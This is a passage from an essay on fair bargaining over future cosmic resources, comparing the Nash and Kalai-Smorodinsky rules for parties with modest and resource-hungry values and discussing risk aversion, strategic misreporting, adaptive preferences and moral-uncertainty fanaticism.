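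They offer three grounds for epsilon-magnanimity. One is that many people alive today would prefer such a future, especially those whose modest interests now lose out because resources are scarce. Another is moral uncertainty. Suppose a ruler is 99 percent confident in total utilitarianism and gives the remaining 1 percent to a view that would be fully satisfied with one galaxy. If both views have utilities from 0 to 1, setting aside one galaxy out of 20 billion costs

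0.99 × 1/20,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000000005

in expected utility and gains 0.01, about 200 million times as much. A different common scale could reverse the result, which is one reason to let imagined delegates bargain instead of adding up utilities. The remaining ground is ordinary decency. People who want to be generous, or who at least want to "not be a complete jerk", could act on that wish for next to nothing.

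Bostrom and colleagues can hold all of this without accepting the Nash solution. Epsilon-magnanimity is a minimum standard that applies only when satisfying a party would take a minute share of resources. The Nash rule would also satisfy such a party, but it would fully satisfy one that needed 30 percent of all resources too.

### Certainty for one side, size for the other

In Forethought's example of a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, utilitarians give up one galaxy out of 20 billion, or 0.000000005 percent of the total. They can get the rest even if they are a small minority, because the majority has little use for it. Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, has a similar example in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

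Parties that want different things can each give up something they hardly value for something they value a great deal. For example, some people care especially about our own solar system, while others don't mind where resources are. Some want resources soon, to help people who are alive now, while others are happy to wait. Because it is so unclear which moral view is right, Forethought also recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy. If one of those views is correct, the future could be close to the best possible, and if not, the loss is small.

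Without a deal, the parties may fight for control of everything. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by continuing to fight. In the standard case, an even contest gives each party a 50% chance of winning everything, so the Nash deal raises the satiable party's expected utility from 0.5 to 1 and the hungry party's from 0.5 to 0.99.

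The gains are easiest to see by considering who would have won:

- If the satiable party would have won the contest, the deal leaves her just as satisfied as before. The hungry party gets the 99 percent that she would not have used.
- If the hungry party would have won, the deal costs him 1 percent. The satiable party goes from nothing to complete satisfaction.

Each case has a probability of one half, so the hungry party's expected gain is ½ × 0.99 − ½ × 0.01 = 0.49, and the satiable party's is ½ × 1 = 0.5. She gives up an even chance of owning the universe for the certainty of getting the small part she needs, and he gives up 1 percent of the universe to avoid an even chance of getting nothing.

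The deal can help both sides even when they are badly mismatched. Suppose the hungry party would win the contest 99.5 percent of the time. He would gain from any deal that gives the satiable party less than 0.5 percent of resources. Her expected utility from the contest is 0.005, which a share of 0.005 percent would match. Any share between 0.005 and 0.5 percent therefore leaves both better off, and a share just under 0.5 percent would leave her almost half satisfied. If one galaxy were enough for her, he should be willing to give it to her as long as her chance of winning was above one in 20 billion.

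In some cases the resource-hungry party also increases the total resources available. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss artificial minds that could have stronger claims to resources than any human. The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise in which these minds get the vast majority of resources and humans keep some. A world with many digital minds would produce far more than a world without them, so a small fraction of its output could be a large amount for humans.

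### Why abundance might discourage conflict

A fight for everything may also become less tempting as there is more to share. Drexler makes this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), as he did in a 2018 talk of the same title. "Paretotopian" alludes to Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's Paretotopian outcomes come close to this standard for almost everyone.

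He considers two parties who each hold half of a stock of resources and asks what happens when the stock grows. If the total grows by 50 percent, an even split gives each party 1.5 times what it had before, while a 90–10 split gives one party 2.7 times as much and the other only 0.3 times. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each party 1,000 times what it had before, while a 90–10 split gives one party 1,800 times as much and the other 200 times. In that case, even the party with the smaller share is far richer than before.

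Drexler measures utility by the logarithm of resources, so every doubling is worth the same. On this scale, going from a half share to a 90 percent share is worth about 0.85 doublings, however large the total. But the gain from an even split rises from about 0.58 doublings if total resources grow by 50 percent to almost 10 if they grow a thousandfold. A party that expects ten doublings has much more to lose by risking a conflict for 0.85 more.

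Suppose a failed attempt to take 90 percent leaves the party with only what it has today. The table shows the highest chance of failure at which the attempt is still worthwhile.

| Party's utility | After 50% growth | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of resources | 59% | 8% |
| Linear in resources | 71% | 44% |
| Linear up to ten times present holdings, then flat | 71% | 0% |

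The logarithmic party, for example, can have about 10 doublings for certain or 10.8 if its attempt succeeds, so it needs a success rate of at least 92 percent. The satiable party in the bottom row gains nothing from a larger share once half of the total exceeds its needs. But the linear party's threshold never falls below 44 percent, however large the total grows, because 90 percent is always worth 1.8 times as much as half. If a failed attempt could destroy what the parties already have, all the thresholds would be lower. Drexler mentions global destruction as one possible consequence of conflict.

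He notes that the logarithm doesn't describe people perfectly. It implies that doubling an income of $100,000 is worth as much as doubling a windfall of $100 million, although most people would work much harder for the first. He also assumes that the parties face what is effectively one decision covering the whole expansion, instead of a series of small ones.

That assumption matters a great deal. In *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024) analyse two agents who share a "pie" and can change it only gradually. In each period, each agent either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to take a fixed fraction of it from the other. If both try to take, their attempts cancel out. An agent's payoff in each period is the size of her slice, so her utility is linear.

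As the pie grows, grabbing a fraction of it becomes more rewarding, but adding to it does not. Suppose each contribution adds 1 unit, an unopposed grab transfers one eighth of the pie to the grabber, and two agents start with half each. If the pie is 2.9 units and the other agent contributes, an agent who also contributes ends the period with 0.5 × 4.9 = 2.45 units, while one who grabs ends with 0.625 × 3.9, or about 2.44. At 3.1 units, contributing yields 2.55 and grabbing yields about 2.56, so both agents start grabbing and the pie stops growing.

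Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that growth eventually stops no matter how much the agents care about the future. The threat of retaliation usually sustains cooperation, but in their model an agent who has taken a larger share can defend it forever. This does not contradict Drexler, because Delgado-Vega and Lee's agents have linear utility and make many small decisions without binding agreements. An AI that works out and carries out a single deal would avoid the problem of deciding step by step, but resource-hungry parties would still have more reason to fight over the terms than Drexler's parties, who have logarithmic utility.

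Drexler also acknowledges that some people want more than others have, or want power over them. Abundance can help somewhat with the desire for relative wealth. In his talk, he imagines billionaires with starships and a global poor who have only orbital spacecraft. He regards the desire for power over other people as a harder problem, because when one person gains it, another loses.

### Values that nobody opposes

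Bostrom and colleagues restrict their principle to values that have at least a little support, face no direct opposition, and compete with other values only for resources. The meat example meets these conditions, since consumers want cheap meat and do not want animals to suffer. Suppressing a rival religion does not, because its followers would object even if it took very few resources. The values of people who need little themselves but object to what others do with distant galaxies also fail the conditions.

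In Forethought's summary, MacAskill worries that opposition can also block uses of resources that a minority values highly. Most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which from a hedonist's perspective might be among the best things money can buy. If a future majority banned the experiences that hedonists valued most, giving them more galaxies would not help much.

Needing few resources is also a limited reason to satisfy a value, because many small claims can add up to a large one. A million modest values that each need one galaxy would use only 0.005 percent of the 20 billion available, but a hundred that each need 1 percent of everything would leave nothing for anyone else.

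### Someone has to care

If nobody holds a value, nobody will negotiate for it. Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways to secure an epsilon-magnanimous future. Many people with different values could each have some influence, or one extremely powerful person could care at least slightly about everyone else's values. Forethought considers concentration of power a serious obstacle to good outcomes through trade, since a small ruling group may include nobody with the right values.

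Modest values may need only a small amount of representation to be satisfied. In an example from Forethought, most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, but improving it takes few resources. A minority who do care could then offer the rest something in exchange for better treatment of digital beings, provided the minority has something to trade.

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gives an extreme illustration of how "a little motivation would go a long way". He imagines a superintelligent AI that controls 10¹¹ galaxies and wants to fill them with paperclips. Its designers have also given it a slight interest in having alien AIs build some small object. Bostrom supposes that the AIs can trade without contact, by predicting what each other would do, and that the paperclip maximiser would give up as many as a billion galaxies to get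 1 percent of the aliens to build the object. Suppose only 1 percent of this goes to the aliens, only 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have only 1 percent of the influence over what they do. Humans would still get 1,000 galaxies. (His formula actually implies an offer of 100 million, which would leave humans with 100 galaxies.)

Forethought's figures on philanthropy suggest that very wealthy people remain somewhat generous. The world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of those earnings. Forethought presents this as evidence that greater wealth may not lead people to spend most of their resources on others. Epsilon-magnanimity requires much less than that, and 6 percent would be ample if it went to the right causes. However, the overall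 rate of giving doesn't show whether any particular modest value gets a share.

However, slight concern may not be enough if the person in power is a total utilitarian. At 500 billion stars per galaxy and 10 billion people per star, he would count setting one galaxy aside as a loss of 5 × 10²¹ lives, however many other galaxies he has. Like the planner with linear utility, he doesn't become more willing to give up a galaxy as his resources grow. A bargain can still secure the galaxy because it gives the satiable party standing of her own and doesn't rely on his generosity.

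### Less to gain for hungry parties

Bostrom argues that for resource-satiable values, it may matter more that a superintelligence gives them some weight than that it gives weight to nothing else. If 1 percent of all resources would fully satisfy the family-minded person, she should prefer an AI that is certain to give her that 1 percent to one with a 90 percent chance of serving her alone. Her expected utility is 1 from the first and 0.9 from the second. The total utilitarian should choose the second, since his expected utility is 0.01 from the first and 0.9 from the second. Bostrom accepts that the case for mixing values is weaker for resource-hungry theories like total utilitarianism, although a single use of resources may sometimes serve two such theories well.

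Two resource-hungry parties also gain little from avoiding a contest, since an even split is worth no more to them than a coin toss for everything. A deal helps them only if fighting would destroy resources or if they value different things. If a war would destroy a tenth of all resources, each party would expect 45% of the original total from fighting and 50% from an even split.

Parties with similar values don't necessarily gain more from trading with each other. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think that spiritual worship is extremely important but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because no single act can worship both deities and Claudia may want things that neither of them needs.

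If harmful threats can be prevented, Forethought expects compromise to produce a mostly great future according to every kind of view it considers except linear ones. It also expects hungry parties to compete with each other often. It roughly guesses that for every person with altruistic preferences at the time of the bargain, about ten people will have roughly linear preferences of some kind. If the altruist is one of those ten, and all ten have equal weight and want different things, the Nash rule gives the altruist only about a tenth of what remains after the satiable parties get their shares.

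## The view that modest values are penalised for being easy to please

The satiable party's 1 percent share can also look like a penalty. Under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, a party usually gets fewer resources the more easily it is satisfied, and its opponent gets the difference. If the party could still have used those resources, it is worse off for being easy to please. This seems especially unfair when people want little because they have never had much.

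### Why the more easily contented party gets less

In 1981 the economists Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved a general version of this pattern. If two parties are bargaining over riskless outcomes, such as fixed shares of a stock of resources, and one is replaced by a more risk-averse party that ranks those outcomes the same way, the other does better under both rules. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, count this among the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature.

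One party is more risk-averse than another if it dislikes every gamble that the other dislikes, and dislikes it more. If the less risk-averse party has utility u, the more risk-averse one has utility k(u), where k is an increasing function that bends downward. Suppose both utilities run from 0 for getting nothing to 1 for getting everything. Because k bends downward, k(u) is greater than u at every share in between, so the more risk-averse party is closer to full satisfaction.

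The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives this result directly because it keeps the two parties equally satisfied. A more risk-averse party that took over the old share would be more satisfied than its opponent, so it would have to give up resources until the two were equally satisfied again.

The Nash rule depends on percentage changes in utility. The more risk-averse party's utility is k(u), where k starts at zero and flattens as it rises, so a 1 percent increase in u raises k(u) by less than 1 percent. That party's utility is therefore less elastic at every share, which gives it a smaller share against a resource-hungry opponent. Volij and Winter compare this to a tax, because the more risk-averse party gets more utility from any certain outcome and the Nash solution passes some of that benefit to the opponent.

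A simple family of curves shows the size of the effect. Let the party's utility be xᵃ, where x is its share and a is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller a is, the faster its returns diminish. The elasticity of this function is a at every share, so under the Nash rule the party gets a times as much as a hungry opponent. That means x = a(1 − x), or

x = a/(1 + a)

| Value of a | Share under Nash | Satisfaction under Nash | Share under Kalai-Smorodinsky | Satisfaction under Kalai-Smorodinsky | Satisfaction with half of everything |
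|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 58% | 38% | 62% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 79% | 16% | 84% | 93% |

When a is 0.1, doubling the party's resources raises its utility by only 7 percent.

### What a contented party loses

One reply is that a fully satiated party loses nothing it cares about. Equal division would take almost half of what the total utilitarian has without benefiting the family-minded person. If we accept her wants as she states them, it is hard to see how the Nash rule has harmed her.

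The reply doesn't work for the party with a = 0.1, which is 79 percent satisfied with its Nash share of 9 percent and would be 93 percent satisfied with half of everything. It would trade its guaranteed share for a gamble with an 85 percent chance of getting half of everything and a 15 percent chance of getting nothing, since 0.85 × 0.93 is slightly more than 0.787, its satisfaction with the Nash share. The party with the utility function log(1 + x/0.01), which gets 23 percent under the Nash rule, would accept a 19 percent chance of getting nothing for the same gamble.

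Parties with a ceiling on their utility lose much less if their needs are small. Suppose the scale of the need is one galaxy out of 20 billion. A party with the bounded function x/(x + k) is more than 99.999 percent satisfied with its Nash share, so having half of everything would add practically nothing. More galaxies continue to matter to parties with diminishing returns but no ceiling. The logarithmic party is 87 percent satisfied with its Nash share, compared with 97 percent if it had half, and the square-root party loses 13 percentage points at any scale.

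A defender of the Nash rule can still argue that the loss is justified, because moving from the Nash deal to equal division would raise the utility of the party with a = 0.1 by 19 percent and lower the hungry party's by 45 percent. But this is a different defence, since the defender now concedes that the modest party has lost something and argues that the hungry party would lose more under equal division, at least in percentage terms.

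### Caution and contentment

Volij and Winter point out that the Nash rule divides a dollar between two risk-averse people without any randomness, yet the division depends on how they feel about gambles. This is odd, and it means that someone who would never risk one happy world to get a second receives a smaller share, even if she thinks that two are exactly twice as good as one.

Volij and Winter separate the two attitudes using Menahem Yaari's 1987 theory of choice. A chance p of getting a share x, and otherwise nothing, is worth p × u(x) in the standard theory and f(p) × x in Yaari's. The party values guaranteed shares in direct proportion to their size, and the function f represents its caution by giving uncertain shares less weight than their probability.

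Suppose one cautious party follows the standard theory with a square-root utility function, and another follows Yaari's theory with f(p) = p². Both are indifferent between a certain 25 percent of resources and a coin toss for everything. The first values both options at 0.5, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The second values both at 0.25, because 0.5² is 0.25. The two parties agree about every gamble that offers one prize or nothing. But against a hungry opponent, the Nash rule gives the first party a third of the resources and the second party half. Volij and Winter prove that two risk-averse parties of Yaari's kind always split equally, however cautious they are.

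The penalty returns if the talks can break down. Suppose the parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a small, fixed chance that both end up with nothing. Turning down an offer is then a gamble between one prize and nothing, so the two cautious parties behave the same way. As the chance of breakdown approaches zero, the share that Yaari's party gets against the hungry opponent approaches a third.

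In a hypothetical bargain, the designers choose whether to include the risk that someone walks out. An AI that calculates a deal doesn't need to include it, so a party that is merely cautious has a good case for an equal share. That case doesn't extend to the family-minded person, whose utility levels off because she has no use for more resources, even when she is certain to get them. To treat the two differently, the AI would have to find out how much each party values amounts it is sure to receive, as well as how it chooses between gambles.

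Rausser and Simon show that, under the Nash rule, a party's share depends systematically on its aversion to gambles that involve bad outcomes, but not on its aversion to gambles among good outcomes. Suppose the square-root party's utility is instead 5x for shares up to 1 percent and √x − 0.05 for larger ones. It ranks gambles as before when every prize is at least 1 percent, and it is less averse only to some gambles that include a smaller prize. Yet the Nash rule now gives it 35.3 percent instead of 33.3.

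Rausser and Simon prove a stronger result for a broad class of utility functions. For almost any bargainer, they can construct another who is more averse to every gamble except those with a chance of very bad outcomes, yet gets more against every opponent under both rules. A party is weaker the more eager it is to avoid ending up with almost nothing. A party that badly needs its first small share may therefore do worse than one with no urgent needs, even if both feel the same about very large amounts.

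### When caution is an advantage

The 1981 theorem covers only riskless agreements. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) show that risk aversion can help a party when an agreement might leave it worse off than no deal, because it then needs better terms to make the risk worth taking.

Suppose two people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1 percent chance of winning $16, and anyone who doesn't win gets $4. If they fail to agree, each gets $5, so a person who agrees and then loses the lottery would have been better off without a deal. Put $4 at a utility of 0 and $16 at 1. For a risk-neutral person, $5 has a utility of 1/12, or about 0.08. Let the other person be cautious enough that $5 has a utility of 0.25, which means that she would give up a certain $5 only for at least a 25 percent chance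 of the large prize. If p is her share of the tickets, the Nash product is

(p − 0.25) × (1 − p − 0.08)

It peaks when the two gains are equal, at p ≈ 0.58. The cautious person gets 58 tickets and her opponent gets 42.

If disagreement instead pays $3, both people are better off with any agreement, but the cautious one has more to lose if they fail to reach one. If $3 has a utility of −0.25 for her and −0.08 for her opponent, the product becomes (p + 0.25) × (1 − p + 0.08), which peaks at p ≈ 0.42. Lowering the disagreement payment by $2 therefore turns her caution from an advantage into a disadvantage.

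The family-minded person could benefit in the same way. Suppose she already has 0.8 percent of all resources, which gives her a utility of 0.8. A proposed deal would give her as much as she wants but might leave her with nothing. Her utility cannot exceed 1, so she should reject the deal if that risk is above 20 percent, however large a share it offers. The total utilitarian would have to make the deal safer to get her agreement.

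Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, separate two effects of a party becoming more risk-averse. Its bargaining position weakens, which helps the opponent. But a risky agreement also becomes less valuable to the party, so there may be less to share, which hurts the opponent. For the utility functions they study, the opponent always gains if the agreement is riskless. The opponent is most likely to lose if the agreement is very risky, the party's alternative is safe, and the party was previously much less risk-averse than the opponent.

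The details of the negotiation can also matter. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* considers people who each demand more than half of some output and wait for the other side to give in, while potential output goes to waste. Nobody knows how risk-averse their opponent is, and more risk-averse people give in sooner. When their potential opponents become more risk-averse, people can gain if everyone belongs to a single population, as the 1981 theorem would suggest, but they lose if the two sides come from separate populations.

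Even full information does not guarantee the usual pattern, in which the more risk-averse bargainer gets the smaller share. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* analyses bargainers who take turns making offers and prefer to settle early, and finds that risk aversion may increase a bargainer's payoff. However, Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds the usual pattern in a model where each side chooses how tough to be and more toughness makes a breakdown more likely.

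An AI that applies the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to fixed shares avoids most of these complications, and the modest party gets less. If it simulates a realistic negotiation instead, the modest party could get either less or more.

### A laboratory test

*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985; journal version 1988) reports three experiments on these predictions. Roth describes the design in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (1986). Participants first made a series of risky choices. In a typical one, they chose between $5 for certain and a lottery with prizes of $16 and $4. Even with such small sums, they differed significantly in how much risk they would take.

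The researchers then paired more risk-averse participants with less risk-averse ones. Each pair played two games in which an agreement led to a lottery with a large and a small prize for each player. The payment for failing to agree was larger than the small prize in the first game and smaller in the second. As in the ticket example, the Nash solution predicts that the more risk-averse player will get better terms in the first game than in the second. Comparing two games between the same players reduces the influence of other differences between them, such as bargaining skill.

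The results went in the predicted direction, but Murnighan and colleagues describe the support as modest, and Volij and Winter call it mild. The games also had a strict deadline, so a player who rejected an offer near the end risked getting no deal. Under that risk, the standard theory and Yaari's theory make similar predictions. The experiments therefore cannot show whether risk aversion would matter if there were no risk of ending without a deal.

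Other influences were sometimes stronger than risk aversion. Roth describes an earlier experiment in which two players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. One player could win $20 and the other $5, and neither got anything after losing the lottery or failing to agree. Because each player had only two possible payoffs, attitudes to risk could not affect the predictions, and the standard theories predicted an equal split of the tickets. When the $5 player didn't know about the $20 prize, agreements clustered around that split. When the $5 player did know, a second cluster appeared, in which the $20 player got 20 percent of the tickets and the $5 player got 80 percent, so that each would win $4 on average.

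Many participants apparently cared about equality in dollars, which has no special role in the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, a later experiment in which one side bears more of the risk, also finds that such risk makes bargaining harder and attributes this to competing ideas of a fair division. If people judge fairness by resources when they bargain over a few dollars, many may object to a rule that gives a modest party 9 percent of everything. However, a range of $12 is too small to reveal much about how people value very large amounts, and Roth allows that risk aversion might matter more with larger prizes.

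### Claiming a larger appetite

If the AI has to ask people what they want, the penalty gives some of them a reason to lie. *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining* (Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian, 1979) shows that when two parties divide a single good under the Nash rule and may report any utility function that doesn't bend upward, each does best to report a straight line. If both do so, they split the good equally. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Joel Sobel, 1981) shows that with several goods, the possible results of strategic reporting include the allocations that a competitive market would produce if both parties started with equal incomes.

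Passing as hungry raises the square-root party's satisfaction from 58 to 71 percent and raises satisfaction for the party with a = 0.1 from 79 to 93 percent. But the family-minded person gains nothing by lying under the Nash rule, because she already gets everything she wants. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, she gets 0.99 percent, but she can get the full 1 percent by slightly exaggerating her need, to 1.0101 percent.

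Exaggerating further can backfire. Suppose the square-root party claims that its utility is x², so that each further unit is worth more than the one before. Someone with that utility function would prefer a coin toss for everything to an equal split. If the rule allows lotteries, the Nash solution is then that coin toss. The square-root party values it at 0.5, less than the 0.58 it would get by telling the truth.

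When many people bargain, lying about having modest values can hurt the hungry most. Suppose 8 billion people divide 20 billion galaxies, and 99 percent of them are modest, with logarithmic utility functions. If everyone is honest, each modest person gets about 2 galaxies and each hungry person about 55. One modest person who successfully claims to be hungry also gets about 55. If all the modest people do this, everyone gets 2.5 galaxies, which leaves the modest slightly better off than under honesty and costs the hungry more than 95 percent of their share.

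People do not always gain by appearing hungrier or bolder than they are. In a version of Osborne's model where people choose their opening demands, less risk-averse people can benefit from pretending to be more risk-averse. Under the Nash rule with fixed shares, people instead have an incentive to appear less risk-averse than they are.

### Acquiring a larger appetite

An AI that could read people's values directly would make false reports useless, but the same incentive could lead people to change their values before the AI reads them.

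If the party with the utility function log(1 + x/0.01) sincerely came to value the same things in direct proportion to their quantity, the Nash rule would give it half of all resources instead of 23 percent. It would then be 85 percent satisfied by its old values, up from 69 percent, but only 50 percent satisfied by its new ones. The change therefore looks worthwhile beforehand but may disappoint the party afterwards.

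A community could make its values hungrier gradually by teaching its children that more descendants or more monuments are always better. People who create new minds with a place in the bargain could do it faster by giving those minds hungry values from the start. The change would have to be real, and it might be hard to undo. Like lying about one's values, it would leave less for everyone else.

The family-minded person has no reason to become resource-hungry. Doing so would get her half of all resources, but her present self has no use for them and might worry about what her future self would neglect. The incentive therefore falls on the parties that the penalty hurts, whose returns diminish but who cannot get enough resources to be fully satisfied.

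The designers could use the values people had on some past date, before anyone knew about the bargain. That would remove the incentive, but it would also ignore sincere changes of mind. For example, people who had recently escaped poverty might have to bargain based on what they wanted when they were poor.

### Wants shaped by having little

Bargaining theory takes each party's wants as given. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen objected to doing this when judging how well people's lives are going. Someone who is hungry, ill and badly housed may still be fairly satisfied if she has learned to want only what she can realistically get. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in Indian society, but only 2.5 percent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with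 about 48 percent of widowers.

Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished them from the wants of someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. The fox's wants change without his noticing, only because the grapes are out of reach. If that is why a person wants little, it seems wrong to use her wants to justify giving her little.

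A bargaining rule can carry past inequality into the future in this way. Suppose two communities have the same capacity to benefit from resources, but each has come to measure its wants against what it is used to. Let the utility of each be log(1 + x/k), where k is 1 percent of all resources for the rich community and 0.01 percent for the poor one. The Nash rule gives the rich community about 66 percent and the poor one about 34 percent. The poor community is also slightly less satisfied by its own standard, at 88 percent compared with 91. (The reverse problem, of people who have acquired expensive tastes, raises a similar question about whether wants should determine shares.)

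By the same mathematics, the powerful have a reason to encourage contentment in others. If a hungry party persuades its square-root opponent to adopt the values of the party with a = 0.1, the hungry party's share rises from 67 to 91 percent. It doesn't have to threaten or deceive anyone during the bargain, because the opponent will sincerely endorse its new values even though it loses most of its former share by holding them.

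Adaptive preferences also weaken the reply that a satiated party loses nothing it cares about. Someone who has given up hope of better housing and no longer wants it loses nothing she cares about when a better house goes to a rich neighbour, yet few people would say she was treated fairly. The complaint is that she would have cared about the house if she had grown up with a reasonable chance of getting it.

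However, many modest wants come from reflection or free choice rather than deprivation. The family-minded person may have thought carefully about what makes her life good and concluded that a planet for her community is enough. Some people have been rich and chosen to live simply. Treating all contentment as a symptom of deprivation would disrespect these people and give them resources that they have good reasons not to want.

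One way to tell the difference would be to ask what each person would want after living with more. An AI might be able to predict this, but abundance shapes wants too, and someone who has had a thousand planets may miss them for reasons that have little to do with what was good for her before. Another is to ask whether a person would still endorse her modest wants once she understood how she came to have them. Someone who had adapted to poverty might not, while the Stoic presumably would.

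Neither test gives an obvious answer for wants on the scale of galaxies. Everyone alive has grown up with a tiny fraction of the resources an advanced AI could reach, and nobody has been able to find out whether they would miss the rest.

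## The view that bargaining gives resource-hungry values too little

The total utilitarian objects that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules take no account of how much is at stake. He thinks a single galaxy could hold far more happy lives than Earth has ever seen, yet these rules would divide galaxies in the same way as slices of cake. He doesn't mind that other people want less than he does.

### What a small share is worth

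Bostrom estimates that the stars within reach could sustain a total of about 10³⁵ biological humans, or 10⁵⁸ digital human minds running on computers, as Pablo (2022) reports on the Effective Altruism Forum. Spread over 20 billion galaxies, the larger figure comes to

10⁵⁸ / (2 × 10¹⁰) = 5 × 10⁴⁷ minds per galaxy

Setting aside one galaxy for the family-minded person therefore lowers the total utilitarian's utility by one 20-billionth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of possible minds by 5 × 10⁴⁷. Both figures describe the same loss, but the bargaining rules use only the utility figure.

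The total utilitarian loses more when the other party's returns diminish slowly. A party with the utility function log(1 + x/0.01) gets 23 percent of resources under the Nash rule and is 69 percent satisfied. With 10 percent of resources it would still be 52 percent satisfied, and the other 13 percent could support about 1.3 × 10⁵⁷ more minds. The total utilitarian thinks it is terrible to give up that many minds to raise someone else's satisfaction by 17 percentage points.

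The number of minds does not affect the division, because multiplying all of a party's utilities by the same number never changes which deal the rules select. The division would be the same if all the stars together could support only ten people.

Defenders of bargaining can reply that the figure of 10⁵⁸ minds settles the dispute in the total utilitarian's favour only if everyone already agrees that more minds are always better. Someone who wanted as many paperclips as possible could cite an even larger number, but few people would give him more galaxies because of it. The family-minded person could also say that her children matter more to her than any number of strangers.

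### Weighing values by their stakes

Still, stakes often seem to matter when one person is unsure which moral view is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is 60 percent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 percent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. She likes meat only slightly more than vegetarian food. Most people would advise her to skip the meat, even though she thinks eating it is probably fine.

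The most popular theory of moral uncertainty supports this advice. Under this theory, a person should maximise expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option according to a moral view is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. The person multiplies each view's figure by her confidence in that view, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If eating meat is worth 1 on the permissive view and −1,000 on the strict one, while abstaining is worth 0 on both, then eating meat has an expected choiceworthiness of

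0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −399.4

and she should abstain. The weighted Nash rule treats the same choice very differently. With only two options, and with each view's worse option as its disagreement point, it selects a lottery in which each view gets its way with a probability equal to her confidence in it. She would eat meat 60 percent of the time, however bad the strict view considers it.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness would give the total utilitarian what he wants. Imagine a decision-maker who must choose whether a galaxy goes to the family-minded person's community or to digital minds. She has confidence p in total utilitarianism and 1 − p in a view that cares only about the community. Let one good life be the common unit, and let the community's happiness count for as much as 10 billion good lives. The galaxy goes to the digital minds if

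p × 5 × 10⁴⁷ > (1 − p) × 10¹⁰

which holds for any p above about 2 × 10⁻³⁸. She could be as good as certain that total utilitarianism is false and still have to follow it.

### Fanaticism

Many philosophers regard this as a serious defect and call it fanaticism, meaning that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff decides everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive, so if she gives insect sentience even a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number of sentient insects is 10¹³, over a thousand times the human population. She therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to insects, even though she believes the effort is almost certainly worthless.

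Total utilitarians should hesitate to welcome this method, because it can favor an even hungrier view over theirs. Someone might think that value grows with the square of the number of minds, perhaps because every pair of minds adds value through the possibility of friendship. On this view, a future with 10⁵⁸ minds is worth 10¹¹⁶. Even at a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the view has an expected stake of 10⁶⁶, a hundred million times the 10⁵⁸ that total utilitarianism would have if it were certain. Total utilitarians would then have to defer to a theory that almost nobody believes wherever the two views disagree.

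He could accept that result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that every way of avoiding fanaticism leads to an objectionable timidity. A timid decision-maker sometimes refuses a very slightly lower chance of success, no matter how much larger the prize would be. If both extremes are unattractive, a method's fanaticism is not enough to rule it out. But a decision-maker who accepts fanaticism on these grounds has no reason to stop at total utilitarianism.

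The Nash model is more resistant to domination by unlikely views. In a simple choice between two options, a view with one-millionth of the weight has a one-in-a-million chance of getting its preferred option, however high the stakes are according to that view. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that an unlikely view can still win outright if a more credible view has far more to lose if they fail to agree.

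For example, let view 1 have 99 percent of the weight and view 2 have 1 percent. View 1 gives its preferred option a utility of 1, the other option 0, and disagreement −200. View 2 gives its preferred option 1 and both the other option and disagreement 0. If the deal gives view 1 its way with probability q, the weighted product is

(200 + q)⁰·⁹⁹ × (1 − q)⁰·⁰¹

Raising q from 0 to 0.01 increases the first factor by about 0.005 percent and lowers the second by about 0.010 percent. The product is largest at q = 0, so the view with 1 percent of the weight wins completely. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open how often this would happen, since there is no fact about what would happen if one person's moral views failed to agree.

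### Finding a common scale

Comparing how much different views have at stake requires a common scale. If every view's utility runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, then every view has the same amount at stake by definition, and the calculation leaves out the total utilitarian's complaint. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that using this scale is a mistake.

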